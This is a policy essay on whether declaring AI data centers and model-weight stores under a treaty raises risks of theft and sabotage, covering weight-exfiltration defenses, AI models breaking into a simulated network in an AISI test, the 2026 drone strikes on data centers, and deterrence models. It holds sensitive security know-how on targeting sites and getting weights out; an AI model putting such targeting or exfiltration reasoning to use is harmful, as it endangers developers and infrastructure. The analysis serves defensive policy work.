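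Developers have been well short of that level. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, a leader of the task force behind the SL5 standard estimated that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic about sites that only run finished models. According to that report, developers could build such sites to SL5 with proven technology if they accept limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. The task force hopes that developers will be able to reach SL5 more generally by 2028 or 2029.

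Official standards are behind too. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) found that the most widely used security standards were not designed for sites that train AI models. NIST, the US standards agency, published the first draft of its own threat analysis, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), only in July. A capable state may therefore already be able to steal weights from many developers without a declaration.

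### Thieves who don't need an address

Remote attacks are also getting cheaper. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported testing two OpenAI models on its hardest simulated company network, which had strong defenses and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that it finished. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the median cost of a break-in as $168 for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. In April, the best model AISI had tested completed an easier, weakly defended network in only 3 of 10 attempts.

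The simulated network had no physical location, so knowing one could not have helped. But the test was easier than a real theft in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, a setup error gave them extra access at the start, and nobody was defending the network. A thief would also have to get terabytes of weights out after breaking in. In September, the security company Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges in one of its test suites but none of the elite ones (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). The results are still bad news for developers, partly because cheap AI hacking helps attackers who could never have afforded a large team. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI to strengthen these attackers in particular.

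The known leaks of leading models did not depend on knowing where the developer stored the weights either. RAND counts at least one such leak, and arguably two. Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023 after the company had shared it with approved researchers, and the French company Mistral blamed a customer's employee for a leak in early 2024. In both cases the weights had already left the developer's sites. These cases are weak evidence about theft by state intelligence services, because a state that stole a model would have good reason to hide the theft. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

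At least for now, declaring a site's location matters less because remote theft is easy. Suppose a rival has a 30% chance of stealing a model over the network and a separate 2% chance of stealing it through an operation at the site, and that declaring the site raises the 2% to 4%. The total risk rises by 1.4 percentage points, from 31.4% to 32.8%.

But developers can guard against cheap hacking by disconnecting their most valuable weights from the internet, as the SL5 standard requires. If that cuts the network risk to 1%, the same declaration raises the total risk from about 3% to about 5%. This two-thirds increase is also larger in absolute terms than the increase when network risk is high. A rival shut out of the network would probably also put more effort into staff, suppliers and buildings. Keeping the address secret therefore protects a developer with good network security more than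 one with poor network security.

### Thieves who could use a list

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) that draws on 21 experts, identifies three kinds of attack that defenders have neglected. Two of them can depend on location. In the first, attackers infer secrets such as encryption keys from the hardware's electromagnetic signals or power use, which often requires getting near the machines or their power supply. IAPS thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against this. In the second, attackers tamper with hardware, or with cables, cooling or power equipment, before it is installed. A state that controls a factory may be able to compromise everything made there, wherever it is sent. But an intelligence service that can reach only a few shipments has to know which ones matter, and a list of sites would help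 it choose.

An intelligence service that recruits insiders would also learn from a declared address where guards and technicians work, but the people with access to the weights may sit in a company office hundreds of miles away. Some experts RAND interviewed wanted to cut the number of such people to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. A building's address reveals less about who these people are when there are fewer of them.

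Algorithmic secrets, the techniques for building better models, depend even less on the data center. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that these secrets are spread across code, documents, conversations and researchers' memories, so they can leak without anyone moving a large file. The experts consulted for the paper rated recruiting or exploiting people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. Knowing who the researchers are would therefore help a rival steal these secrets more than knowing where the data centers are.

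Thieves who need an address can already find the location of a famous campus. When a data center is abroad, the host government also knows its address, so declaring the site to the treaty partner would not help the host find it. IAPS expects companies to build many AI data centers outside the West, where it considers them especially vulnerable. RAND warns that weights are much harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services target organizations on their own soil.

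A complete list also shows a rival where to focus its effort. Even the most capable states carry out only a few top-priority operations at a time. Suppose a country has 50 compute sites, three of which hold an unreleased model, and a rival can target three sites a year. If the rival chooses at random, it will find a site with the model about once every five or six years. If chip counts let it narrow the choice to the ten largest sites, and all three sites with the model are among them, it will find almost one a year. If the list names the sites that store the model, the rival can target all three in one year.

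Satellites already help spies pick out the largest sites, so a list of buildings would help them less than it would help someone choosing blindly. They would gain much more from a list of where weights are stored, including backups at sites without AI chips, which a register of compute sites would leave out.

### Why extra copies help thieves

Extra missiles at extra bases make a nuclear force safer, but a thief needs only one copy of the weights. If each site has the same independent chance *p* of suffering a theft in a given year, the chance of at least one theft at *n* sites is:

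chance of theft = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The table uses a 2% yearly chance of theft at each site. For comparison, it gives each site a 5% yearly chance of losing its copy to a fire, an attack or some other disaster. Both figures are hypothetical.

| Sites with a copy | Chance that a thief gets the weights | Chance that the owner loses every copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 4% | 1 in 400 |
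| 3 | 6% | 1 in 8,000 |
| 5 | 10% | 1 in 3.2 million |
| 20 | 33% | Practically zero |

The second and third copies of the weights provide nearly all the protection needed against loss, and further copies mostly give thieves more places to try to steal them.

A declaration does more harm when copies of the weights are kept at many sites. If it raised the yearly chance of theft at each site from 2% to 3%, a developer with one site would face one extra percentage point of risk, while a developer with 20 sites would see its yearly chance of at least one theft rise from 33% to 46%.

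Real sites differ in security and share some risks. If they all run the same software, one flaw can expose all of them. A developer with 20 sites may therefore face less risk than the formula suggests, because the thefts would tend to happen together. The weakest site can also matter more than the number of sites. Four sites with a 2% risk and a neglected backup with a 20% risk have a combined risk of about 26%. RAND includes less secure extra copies among its 38 routes and warns that such a copy can defeat a system that is otherwise well protected. A rival with a list of storage sites would know where to look for the neglected one.

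Developers can't keep just one copy. During a long training run, they regularly save checkpoints of the unfinished model so that a crash does not destroy months of work. FAI points out that each checkpoint is also "a portable copy of the model." Serving customers puts copies in more places, often on rented chips in shared data centers, and *CloakLM* (2026) notes that the weights stay unchanged there through millions of requests. A developer has more choice with an unreleased model, and could reasonably keep it at two or three sites.

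### Defenses at a known address

Encryption protects a backup even if its location is known. A thief who takes the drives can't use the weights without the keys, so the owner should keep the keys somewhere else. RAND expects some encryption of stored weights even at SL1.

A site that runs the model is harder to protect this way, because the chips have to decrypt the weights to use them. Anthropic notes in a paper on confidential inference that methods for computing on encrypted data are not yet practical at this scale. The best available substitute is confidential computing, in which the chip decrypts the weights inside a protected area that even the data center's operator should not be able to read. This works well against a remote intruder who has taken over the surrounding computers. But Thiergart and colleagues point out that the makers of commercial AI chips do not design this protection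 to withstand physical attacks. It is therefore least reliable against a thief inside the building, who is also the thief most likely to have benefited from knowing the address.

The SL5 standard guards against that thief through measures for the building, its equipment, and its staff. It requires walls that block electronic signals, checks on suppliers and hardware, and at least two authorized people in the secure area at all times. None of these measures depends on a secret address. The standard also keeps each group of machines with direct access to the weights in a single building, with no network link to any similar group elsewhere, so large transfers between groups have to be carried on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this could make it infeasible to train a model across distant data centers.

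Keeping the weights at only a few sites is one of RAND's most urgent recommendations, and it makes the other defenses affordable. Limiting the sites still helps after they are declared, but less, because each one is more valuable and a rival can concentrate on it.

Limits on outgoing data are the best network defense for a known site because they work regardless of how the thief got in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes through its connections. This defense suits model weights unusually well because the files are so large. If hardware limited outgoing data to one gigabyte a day, stealing the two-terabyte file of a model with a trillion weights would take about five and a half years, even if nobody noticed and the thief used the entire daily allowance.

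The limit is harder to apply to a popular service. Ten billion words a day is about 60 gigabytes of text, and a thief with the same allowance could remove the two terabytes in about a month. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests compressing the text, because language compresses much better than weights. If compression cut the text to a tenth of its size, the limit could fall to 6 gigabytes a day and the theft would take about 11 months.

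The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought they would be extremely useful and barely affect legitimate users, while others thought they would be ineffective and disrupt normal service. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that Anthropic now uses such limits. They don't stop someone from walking out with a drive, so a known site also needs guards and encryption.

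A treaty might even encourage developers to install them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes similar limits to show inspectors that a group of chips can answer users' questions but can't efficiently join a large training run elsewhere. The same hardware could also slow down a thief. But inspectors could create new risks. Baker and colleagues suggest attaching devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and they warn that verification without adequate restraint could compromise sensitive information. A compromised device could give a rival far more information than the site's address would, because it would be inside the site's defenses.

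## Would a declared data center be easier to sabotage?

A saboteur has to know where a data center is to damage the building, but not to attack it through a computer network. There was little evidence of how data centers fare in a physical attack until 2026, when Iranian drones hit sites belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel.

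### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

After the war began on February 28, 2026, Iran retaliated against Gulf states that hosted American forces. Before dawn on March 1, Iranian drones struck two AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers* calls this the first time a country had deliberately attacked commercial data centers in wartime. AWS reported damage to structures and power supplies, and water damage from firefighting. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) describes failures of banking, payment and delivery services across the region.

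AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centers kept separate so that one accident can't stop them all. On March 31 Iranian state media named Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and other American companies as targets, and the next day a drone reportedly hit an AWS site in Bahrain again. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the loss of a second zone that month took the whole Bahrain region offline.

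In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). On September 15, AWS announced that it could not restore data that customers had kept only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three UAE zones. It said the damage in Bahrain spanned several zones and exceeded what its backup arrangements could withstand. That is consistent with a missile strike in July but doesn't confirm one, because two zones had already failed by April. By the time of the announcement, most customers in both regions had moved elsewhere, many of them using backups.

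The effect on investment is harder to judge. AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, considers AI investments there riskier since the strikes, but Soliman (2026) argues in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* that Iran wanted to make investors hesitate and failed. The largest project at stake is a five-gigawatt AI campus near Abu Dhabi. The Emirati government expected OpenAI to take a fifth of it, but OpenAI had still not signed a lease by September 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. The two sides had announced the plan in May 2025, nine months before the war started, so the strikes can't fully explain the delay.

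The design of the campus has probably changed more than its financing. Emirati officials had wanted a single campus of 26 square kilometers. Six people told Reuters that the officials now expect to spread most of it around the country and are considering air defenses and underground buildings (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). G42, the Emirati company in charge, says that work is progressing as planned.

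### How Iran chose its targets

No treaty had declared any of these sites, and how Iran learned their addresses is not public. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* considers it highly likely that Iran hit the two UAE sites on purpose, given that its drones can easily hit something as large as a data center. It also concludes with fair confidence that Iran did not know whether American or Israeli forces used the buildings.

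Iranian media said that the Revolutionary Guard had attacked Amazon data centers "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting its enemies' military and intelligence work. *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis in Just Security, doubts that bombing a building would reveal its role and notes that the law requires an attacker to establish a military use before striking. The analysis found no public evidence of military use. The United States generally requires contractors to store government data on American soil or on US military bases, though an official can authorize exceptions.

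RUSI suggests three motives: to impose costs on the Gulf states and American companies, to disrupt or learn about military computing, and to disturb daily life. An attacker could have achieved the first and third aims by striking almost any large data center run by an American company. A treaty declaration would have added very little risk from an attacker with those aims, and keeping the building's purpose secret would not have protected it.

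The Abu Dhabi campus is a clearer test of whether an undeclared site stays hidden. In April 2026 Iran's armed forces released a video with a map showing where the campus's first phase, Stargate UAE, was being built, captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people familiar with the project confirmed the location to Reuters, which reported that it had not been publicly known. Iran has far weaker satellites than the United States or China, but it still found the site, whether by satellite or through an informant. However, this was an enormous construction project near an air base that Iran was already attacking. The case supports the view that the largest sites are visible even if undeclared, but it isn't evidence about whether a site with a thousand chips would stay hidden.

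Ukraine had even less to discover when its drones hit three data centers of the Russian internet company Yandex in October 2026. The data centers housed Yandex's three supercomputers, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* takes their locations from the company's own blog.

### Comparison with silos and mobile launchers

A data center stays at its declared address, as a missile silo does, but it is about as easy to damage as a mobile missile launcher. A silo hardened to 2,000 psi can withstand roughly 400 times the pressure that wrecks most ordinary buildings (around 5 psi). A mobile launcher is much weaker than a silo, but two hours after leaving its garrison it could be anywhere in an area of 11,300 square kilometers.

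A silo also only has to keep one missile in working order until launch, whereas 10,000 H100s need power and cooling throughout a training run of 10^26 operations, which takes them about four months. Kahn notes that much of the power and cooling equipment stands outdoors, and that data centers' fences, cameras and guards are meant to stop intruders on the ground. An attack can therefore shut down a site without touching the chips. The owner can end such an outage by repairing the equipment, while a fire among the chips may destroy them.

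Data centers are also more concentrated than land-based missiles. The United States has spread its missiles among 400 silos. The first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus would put a $30 billion computing cluster in one place, within range of drones that cost tens of thousands of dollars each.

### What protection costs

Shielding outdoor equipment is probably the cheapest physical protection. It can stop a small drone but not a cruise missile. Antoniuk (2026), in *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats*, reports that some Russian operators have started shielding theirs. A decree President Putin signed in August lets the government temporarily take control of critical infrastructure if its owners fail to protect it.

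Air defenses can stop some of both, but a large building needs only one failure. If each drone has the same independent chance of interception, the chance that at least one gets through rises quickly with the number launched:

| Drones intercepted | 5 launched | 20 launched | 50 launched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 41% | 88% | 99% |
| 95% | 23% | 64% | 92% |
| 99% | 5% | 18% | 39% |

The table shows the chance of some damage rather than total loss, because one drone will rarely destroy a whole campus. Interceptors that guard a data center are also unavailable to protect an airfield or a desalination plant, and RUSI lists using up the Gulf states' stocks of air defense missiles among Iran's aims.

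Estimates of the cost of burial differ widely. Larry Hall, who owns an American bunker company, estimates that an underground data center costs more than $2,000 per square foot, twice as much as one above ground, and takes over three years to build instead of one and a half to three (Jones 2026, *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*). At that price, a shelter the size of a city block would cost about $200 million, not including power, cooling and servers. If a one-gigawatt cluster needed four million square feet, burying it would add about $4 billion, or 13% of the $30 billion that the first phase in Abu Dhabi is supposed to cost.

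Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) are much more pessimistic in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect construction to take three to five times as long as usual, total spending to reach several hundred billion dollars, and later expansion to be prohibitively difficult. Neither estimate is solid for a gigawatt site, because they show no calculation and Hall sells bunkers, mostly to clients who want something smaller than a city block. Cooling is likely to cause the most trouble, because the site would give off about a gigawatt of heat that has to reach the surface somewhere. Burial would therefore protect the chips better than the site's ability to keep running.

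Dispersal limits how much one attack can destroy. If the UAE divided its five gigawatts equally among 25 sites, it would lose 12% of its capacity if three were destroyed. Dispersal also makes spare capacity cheaper, because an owner with 25 sites could replace any one of them by adding 4% more capacity, whereas an owner with one site would need a complete second one.

Dispersal wouldn't hide a program of this size, though. Each of the 25 sites would still draw 200 megawatts, enough to power more than 100,000 H100s, and a foreign government could easily spot it. Satellites often miss sites of about 1,000 chips, but the UAE would need thousands of sites that small. A rival would learn little from a list of the 25 sites because it could already see them, but it would learn a great deal from a list of the small ones.

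Dispersal also makes theft easier if each site needs its own copy of the weights. The SL5 security standard would make it hard to train one model across all 25 sites.

### Weights and chips after an attack

The earlier arithmetic about copies is correct only if disasters at different sites are independent, but several AWS zones in Bahrain failed in the same war. Copies protect against an attack only if they are far enough apart that one enemy is unlikely to hit them all.

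Keeping backup copies of model weights is cheap. Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist whom Jones interviewed, calls copies in other regions the cheapest way to protect data. A one-gigabit-per-second connection could send the two terabytes of a trillion-weight model to another continent in about four and a half hours. A developer that limits outgoing data to prevent theft could send an encrypted drive instead. If it also stored its training checkpoints elsewhere, an attack would erase only the training done since the last checkpoint.

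Chips have no such backup. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, replacing 100,000 of them would cost about $3 billion, and the owner would have to wait for new ones to be made or take chips from other work. Some owners would also struggle to buy replacements. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' article, Russia will probably have great difficulty replacing the Nvidia A100 chips used in Yandex's supercomputers because it lacks access to advanced American chips.

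A physical attack on one site is therefore likely to delay a well-prepared AI project without erasing its results. The length of the delay depends on how many chips the owner has left. Just Security argues that destroying a data center brings little military advantage if the enemy can recover the data from another, but may bring a lot if the enemy uses the site to train or run military AI. Keeping well-separated copies of the data thus removes one reason to attack, but an attacker may still want to destroy the chips.

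### What an attacker needs besides the address

An attacker who knows only the address of a large campus may still lack most of the information needed to sabotage it. On a campus of 26 square kilometers, a building of 100,000 square feet, about the historical average for a data center, covers less than 1/2,500 of the land. Satellite images are a poor guide to which halls hold working chips, what the site depends on for power and cooling, or how long it could run on its reserves. An attacker with those details could do more damage with fewer weapons, or cause an outage through a cyberattack. A treaty that asked for these details would add risk even at a site whose location is already well known.

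The most sensitive detail is often which site matters. The Intercept (2026) reports that Microsoft reserves data centers in Des Moines, Iowa, and in Northern Virginia for the Pentagon, and that Amazon has similar sites but has not published their locations. A rival could probably find most of Amazon's large data centers on its own, but it would have to guess which ones were the Pentagon's unless the register marked them. The draft by Scher and colleagues would put military data centers on the register. This kind of information goes out of date faster for ordinary commercial sites because, as RUSI notes, cloud companies can move work between regions almost without interruption.

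An attacker also wants to know whether the attack worked. After the March strikes, AWS described the damage on a public web page so that customers could decide whether to move their workloads, and Iran could read it too. A treaty that required prompt updates on the number of working chips would give similar information to an attacker that was a party to it.

### Vulnerability as a deterrent

The discussion so far assumes that making a site hard to attack is good for both its owner and the treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues disagree when the owner is a state trying to dominate its rivals with superintelligence. Rivals would have reason to disable such a project, because the state could impose its will on them if it succeeded and would endanger everyone if it lost control of the system. Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals could do this, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage, and that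 a state expecting sabotage would not try to dominate them in the first place. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy.

Hendrycks and colleagues put physical strikes near the top of their escalation ladder, above espionage, covert sabotage and open cyberattacks and just below wider hostilities. They consider such strikes "likely unnecessary." If they are right, declared addresses matter little to MAIM, because addresses would help mainly with physical strikes, and spies and hackers can do most of their work without them.

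According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, this kind of deterrence is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's projects and can sabotage them, and governments could improve both abilities. A register of compute sites would only partly improve visibility, because it would show where a rival could train a dangerous model but not whether the rival was doing so.

The threat is weaker because the weights can survive an attack on a data center. To stop a project, a rival would have to disable most of the owner's large clusters or corrupt the model without anyone noticing. MAIM is therefore a more convincing threat against a project that needs one enormous site than against one that can train across many.

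The draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It* relies on a similar threat against persistent violators, but its members would have agreed in advance on what counts as a violation. Under MAIM, each state decides for itself which projects are intolerable.

### Escalation, false alarms and hidden sites

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that MAIM could become dangerously unstable if AI projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, because that would leave only the threat of missile strikes. A missile strike on another nuclear power's territory could start a war that does far more damage than the loss of a data center. Hendrycks and colleagues would reduce this danger by developing better cyberattacks, by making clear in advance which actions would provoke which responses, and by building data centers far from cities.

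The attacks of 2026 don't settle the question, because the countries involved were already at war, but they show that attacks on data centers can continue once they start. Ukraine hit a Yandex data center in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers, and within about a week it hit another Russian data center, belonging to Sberbank.

False alarms are a harder problem. Suppose that two of a country's 100 large compute sites are running a forbidden project, and that a rival's intelligence service would flag 90% of such sites but also 5% of innocent ones. It would flag about seven sites on average, about five of them innocent. Iran attacked Amazon's buildings apparently without knowing what they were for, so poor information will not always stop an attacker.

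Accidents could cause false alarms too. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the results of training runs are unpredictable, so a saboteur can pass off many cyberattacks as ordinary failures. For the same reason, a government that expects sabotage may mistake an ordinary failure for an attack and retaliate.

Their answer to false alarms is more transparency. A state that could threaten sabotage could also demand inspections, and then spare the data centers that only serve customers. They suggest that AI systems might one day carry out the inspections and report only whether a site was complying. By this argument, a declaration could make most sites safer, because innocent owners could prove their innocence. But that benefit depends on the inspections, since a list of addresses can't prove that a site is innocent. It also depends on the attacker wanting to spare innocent sites, and Iran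 did not want to.

The best-supported objection is that the threat of attack gives owners a motive to hide or fortify their sites. The UAE is already considering putting its most sensitive data inside mountains. Russia is looking at camouflaging its data centers and may move some underground (Cawley, 2026, *Russia wants to camouflage its data centers to stop them being bombed*). Both countries are reacting to drones, and neither is known to be protecting a bid for superintelligence, but the same measures would also make a secret AI project harder to find and disable.

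Hendrycks and colleagues foresee this and propose formal understandings not to fortify data centers. Their model is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. They add that a buried site would take years to build, that insiders and hackers could still reach it, and that rivals could threaten the owner's other assets in the meantime.

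The precedent is mixed, because the treaty lasted 30 years but the United States withdrew in 2002, partly because it wanted defenses against smaller states that had never joined. An agreement between the United States and China on data centers would have the same problem. It would not bind Iran, and few governments would leave a $30 billion cluster open to Iranian drones to reassure China. A narrower agreement might permit shields and air defenses that stop drones but forbid deep burial, which would leave the site exposed to a major power's missiles. That ban would depart from START, which let each side harden its silos as much as it liked, as long as the other could still count what was in them.

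## Is the risk comparable with the one accepted under START?

When Washington and Moscow declared their silos, each judged that the other would not gain enough from the information to make an attack worthwhile. Coe and Vaynman modeled mathematically when a state can safely accept monitoring. By the logic of their model, declaring the location of a large data center probably adds no more risk than declaring a silo did. This argument is weaker for small compute sites and stores of model weights.

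### When a state can afford to be monitored

In the model, two states are in a dispute. State A monitors state B, which may secretly arm. In each period, A either offers B a settlement or takes a costly action against it, such as a war, a limited strike, sanctions or an arms buildup. Even if B accepts the offer, it can spend money on arming, which may succeed and would then win it better settlements later. B also chooses whether to stay closed, which leaves A with only its own intelligence, or to allow monitoring by admitting inspectors or reporting data, as in a treaty declaration.

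Openness makes A more likely to catch B arming, but A can also learn things that would help it in a conflict, such as where B's forces are weak. Coe and Vaynman derive two requirements from this. The transparency requirement is that A must detect cheating often enough to deter B. The security requirement is that A must not learn so much that it would rather attack than keep the deal.

In the model, if monitoring revealed nothing except arming, the two states could always reach a deal despite their distrust, even if B could arm quickly and A could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, A would see B's arming at once, and its response would take as long as it would without a deal. A would therefore be no worse off militarily, and both states would avoid the costs of arming and conflict.

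For a deal with monitoring, the security requirement is:

1 + δW(A,open) − k + δ[λW(B,armed) + (1 − λ)V(B,closed)] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| δ | How much a state values the next period compared with this one | 0.9 |
| λ | Chance that one period of arming succeeds | 0.3 |
| k | Cost to B of one period of arming | 0.1 |
| W(A,open) | A's value from conflict while B is open to monitoring | Depends on what monitoring reveals |
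| W(B,armed) | B's value from conflict once it has armed | 8 |
| V(B,closed) | B's value with no deal, while closed to monitoring and not yet armed | 3.5 |
| 1/(1 − δ) | Total value of the dispute over all periods | 10 |

The left side adds what the two states could get by breaking the deal. The 1 stands for the current period, which they have already settled. The next term is what A would get by attacking in the following period, while B is still open. The rest is what B could expect if it shut the inspectors out and armed. If the sum is greater than the value of the whole dispute, no settlement can give both states enough to keep them in the deal.

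### A worked example

These numbers are hypothetical. If conflict breaks out while B is closed and unarmed, A gets 4.5, B gets 3.5, and the conflict destroys the remaining 2. If it breaks out after B has armed, A gets 1 and B gets 8.

Without a deal, these two states would fight. B could expect about 5.57 if it kept arming in peace until it succeeded, by the formula in the online appendix to Coe and Vaynman. A would want at least the 4.5 it could get by fighting. Peace would therefore require 10.07 in total, but the expected cost of arming leaves only 9.73 to divide. B's value with no deal is thus its value from conflict, 3.5.

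The security requirement becomes:

1 + 0.9 × W(A,open) − 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 3.5) ≤ 10

A deal is possible as long as W(A,open) is no more than about 5.26. Monitoring can therefore improve A's prospects in a conflict by up to about 17%, from 4.5 to 5.26, without ruling out a deal.

Now suppose that monitoring raises A's value from conflict to 5 and lowers B's to 3.2. The deal meets the security requirement, but A must also catch enough cheating. The transparency requirement in this case is:

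δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W(B,armed) − W(B,open)]

Here τ is the chance that A detects B's arming before it succeeds, W(B,open) is B's conflict value of 3.2, and S is the value that conflict would destroy, 10 − 5 − 3.2 = 1.8. The left side is what B risks losing, and the right side is B's temptation to cheat. With these numbers, 0.486 + 1.134τ must be at least 1.196, so A must detect cheating at least 63% of the time.

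If monitoring gave A no advantage in a conflict, a detection rate of 46% would be enough. If it raised A's value to 5.26 while B's stayed at 3.2, A would need a detection rate of about 80%. The required rate rises with the advantage A gains from monitoring, because A can get more by attacking and therefore has less to offer B for complying.

Nobody can measure these values for a real treaty, so Coe and Vaynman test the model on past negotiations. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and which spies could easily count. They never agreed to limit armies or air forces, because such limits would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard." This pattern fits the model, but much of the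 evidence comes from officials who were arguing against inspections at the time. Officials can cite security even when they dislike a treaty for other reasons.

### Nuclear and AI sites compared

START's declarations probably did little to improve how well either side could expect to do in a conflict, because each side already knew where the other's silos were, and enough other weapons would have survived an attack for the side that was hit to retaliate.

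| | Silo | Mobile launcher | Data center | Weight store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a rival already knew | Its position, from satellites | The garrison, but not a reliable count | Most large sites, few small ones | Very little |
| What a declaration adds | Rounded coordinates and an official count | The count and the garrison's address, but no position in the field | Almost nothing for a famous campus, the whole address for a small site | A place for a thief to start |
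| What survives an attack | Some silos, and submarines at sea | Launchers already in the field | The owner's other clusters, and weights stored elsewhere | The original after a theft, any backups after sabotage |
| Whether the owner can reverse the loss | Not during a war | Not during a war | Yes, over months or years, if it can buy chips | Yes for a destroyed copy with a backup, no for a stolen one |
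| Whether the victim can retaliate | Yes, with surviving nuclear weapons | Yes, often with the launchers themselves | With other weapons, if it knows who attacked | Only if it notices the theft and identifies the thief |

Declaring a small compute site exposes it more than declaring either kind of missile did. The closest nuclear equivalent to its address would be a launcher's position in the field, which START never required a party to declare.

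An attack on a data center has lower stakes than an attack on a silo. Losing a cluster of 100,000 chips costs a country billions of dollars and sets its work back by perhaps a year or more, while an attack on its silos means nuclear war. The lower stakes favor an AI treaty, but they also make an attack on a data center more tempting, since the attacker has less to fear.

### Deterring attacks on data centers

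START's parties knew roughly how much of their forces had to survive an attack to keep the peace. No government has worked out how many of its chips would have to survive an attack to keep it safe, and it can't use surviving chips to retaliate.

How much this matters depends on what a country would lose along with its data centers. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about how dangerous the race is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of mental work at least as well as people. One of them, the political scientist James Fearon, argues that even AGI would not let a country reliably disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival. The attacker could never test such a strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, vary its routines or find other ways to deliver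 its weapons. A nuclear power that lost the race to AGI would therefore still be extremely hard to conquer.

If Fearon is right, declaring compute sites puts less at risk than declaring silos did, because the owner would still have its nuclear deterrent after losing every data center. Hendrycks and colleagues assume instead that a state with superintelligence could impose its will on even nuclear-armed rivals. On that view, losing the ability to compete in AI could be as serious as losing a missile force.

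Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, thinks stability depends more on what leaders believe AGI can do than on what it can actually do. A government that expected its rival to gain a decisive lead might attack even if Fearon were right.

Mueller expects the American and Chinese militaries, including their nuclear weapons, to discourage large attacks on each other's AI industries. But there must be some level of damage below which a nuclear response would not be credible, and nobody can be sure what that level is. The threat of retaliation in kind may not deter attacks either, since a state that is losing the race might accept losing some of its own data centers to destroy its rival's better ones. A state that expects its sabotage to stay secret may not fear retaliation, although Mueller notes that attacks small enough to hide may also achieve less.

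In Coe and Vaynman's terms, nuclear weapons reduce the value of a large, open attack on data centers much more than the value of a small or covert one. Disclosing details that help a saboteur is therefore more likely to violate the security requirement than disclosing the coordinates of a well-known data center campus.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose the nearest thing to survivability for compute. Drawing on what stabilized the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War, their strategy would make the American AI industry resilient enough that an attack would not disrupt its progress, so a rival would have less reason to attack. In an earlier paper, Mueller points out two problems with such defenses. The owner pays most of the cost in advance, and an attacker can still choose whichever weak points remain. Resilience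 also replaces only part of what surviving missiles provided, because it lets the victim carry on but does not hurt the attacker.

### Theft, outsiders and unequal secrets

The game-theoretic model leaves out theft, an important way to exploit a declaration. In the model, A has to choose between keeping the deal and using what it has learned, because a costly action against B ends the game. But A could steal model weights in peacetime and keep receiving B's declarations, and B might never find out. A treaty could therefore satisfy the security requirement and still lead to the theft of a developer's most valuable model.

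Mueller thinks China might even prefer theft to sabotage. If China expected to be better than the United States at putting AGI to use, it could let American companies build it first and concentrate on stealing the results. Still, most ways of stealing the weights don't require knowing where they are stored, so most of this danger would exist even without a treaty.

The model also includes only two countries, and each has something to lose if the deal collapses. Iran had no such stake when its drones hit Amazon's data centers in the Gulf. In 1991, very few countries outside the treaty could have damaged an American or Soviet silo, even with its exact coordinates, whereas many more countries and some armed groups could damage a data center now. A leaked list of data centers would therefore be useful to far more attackers than a leaked list of silos would have been.

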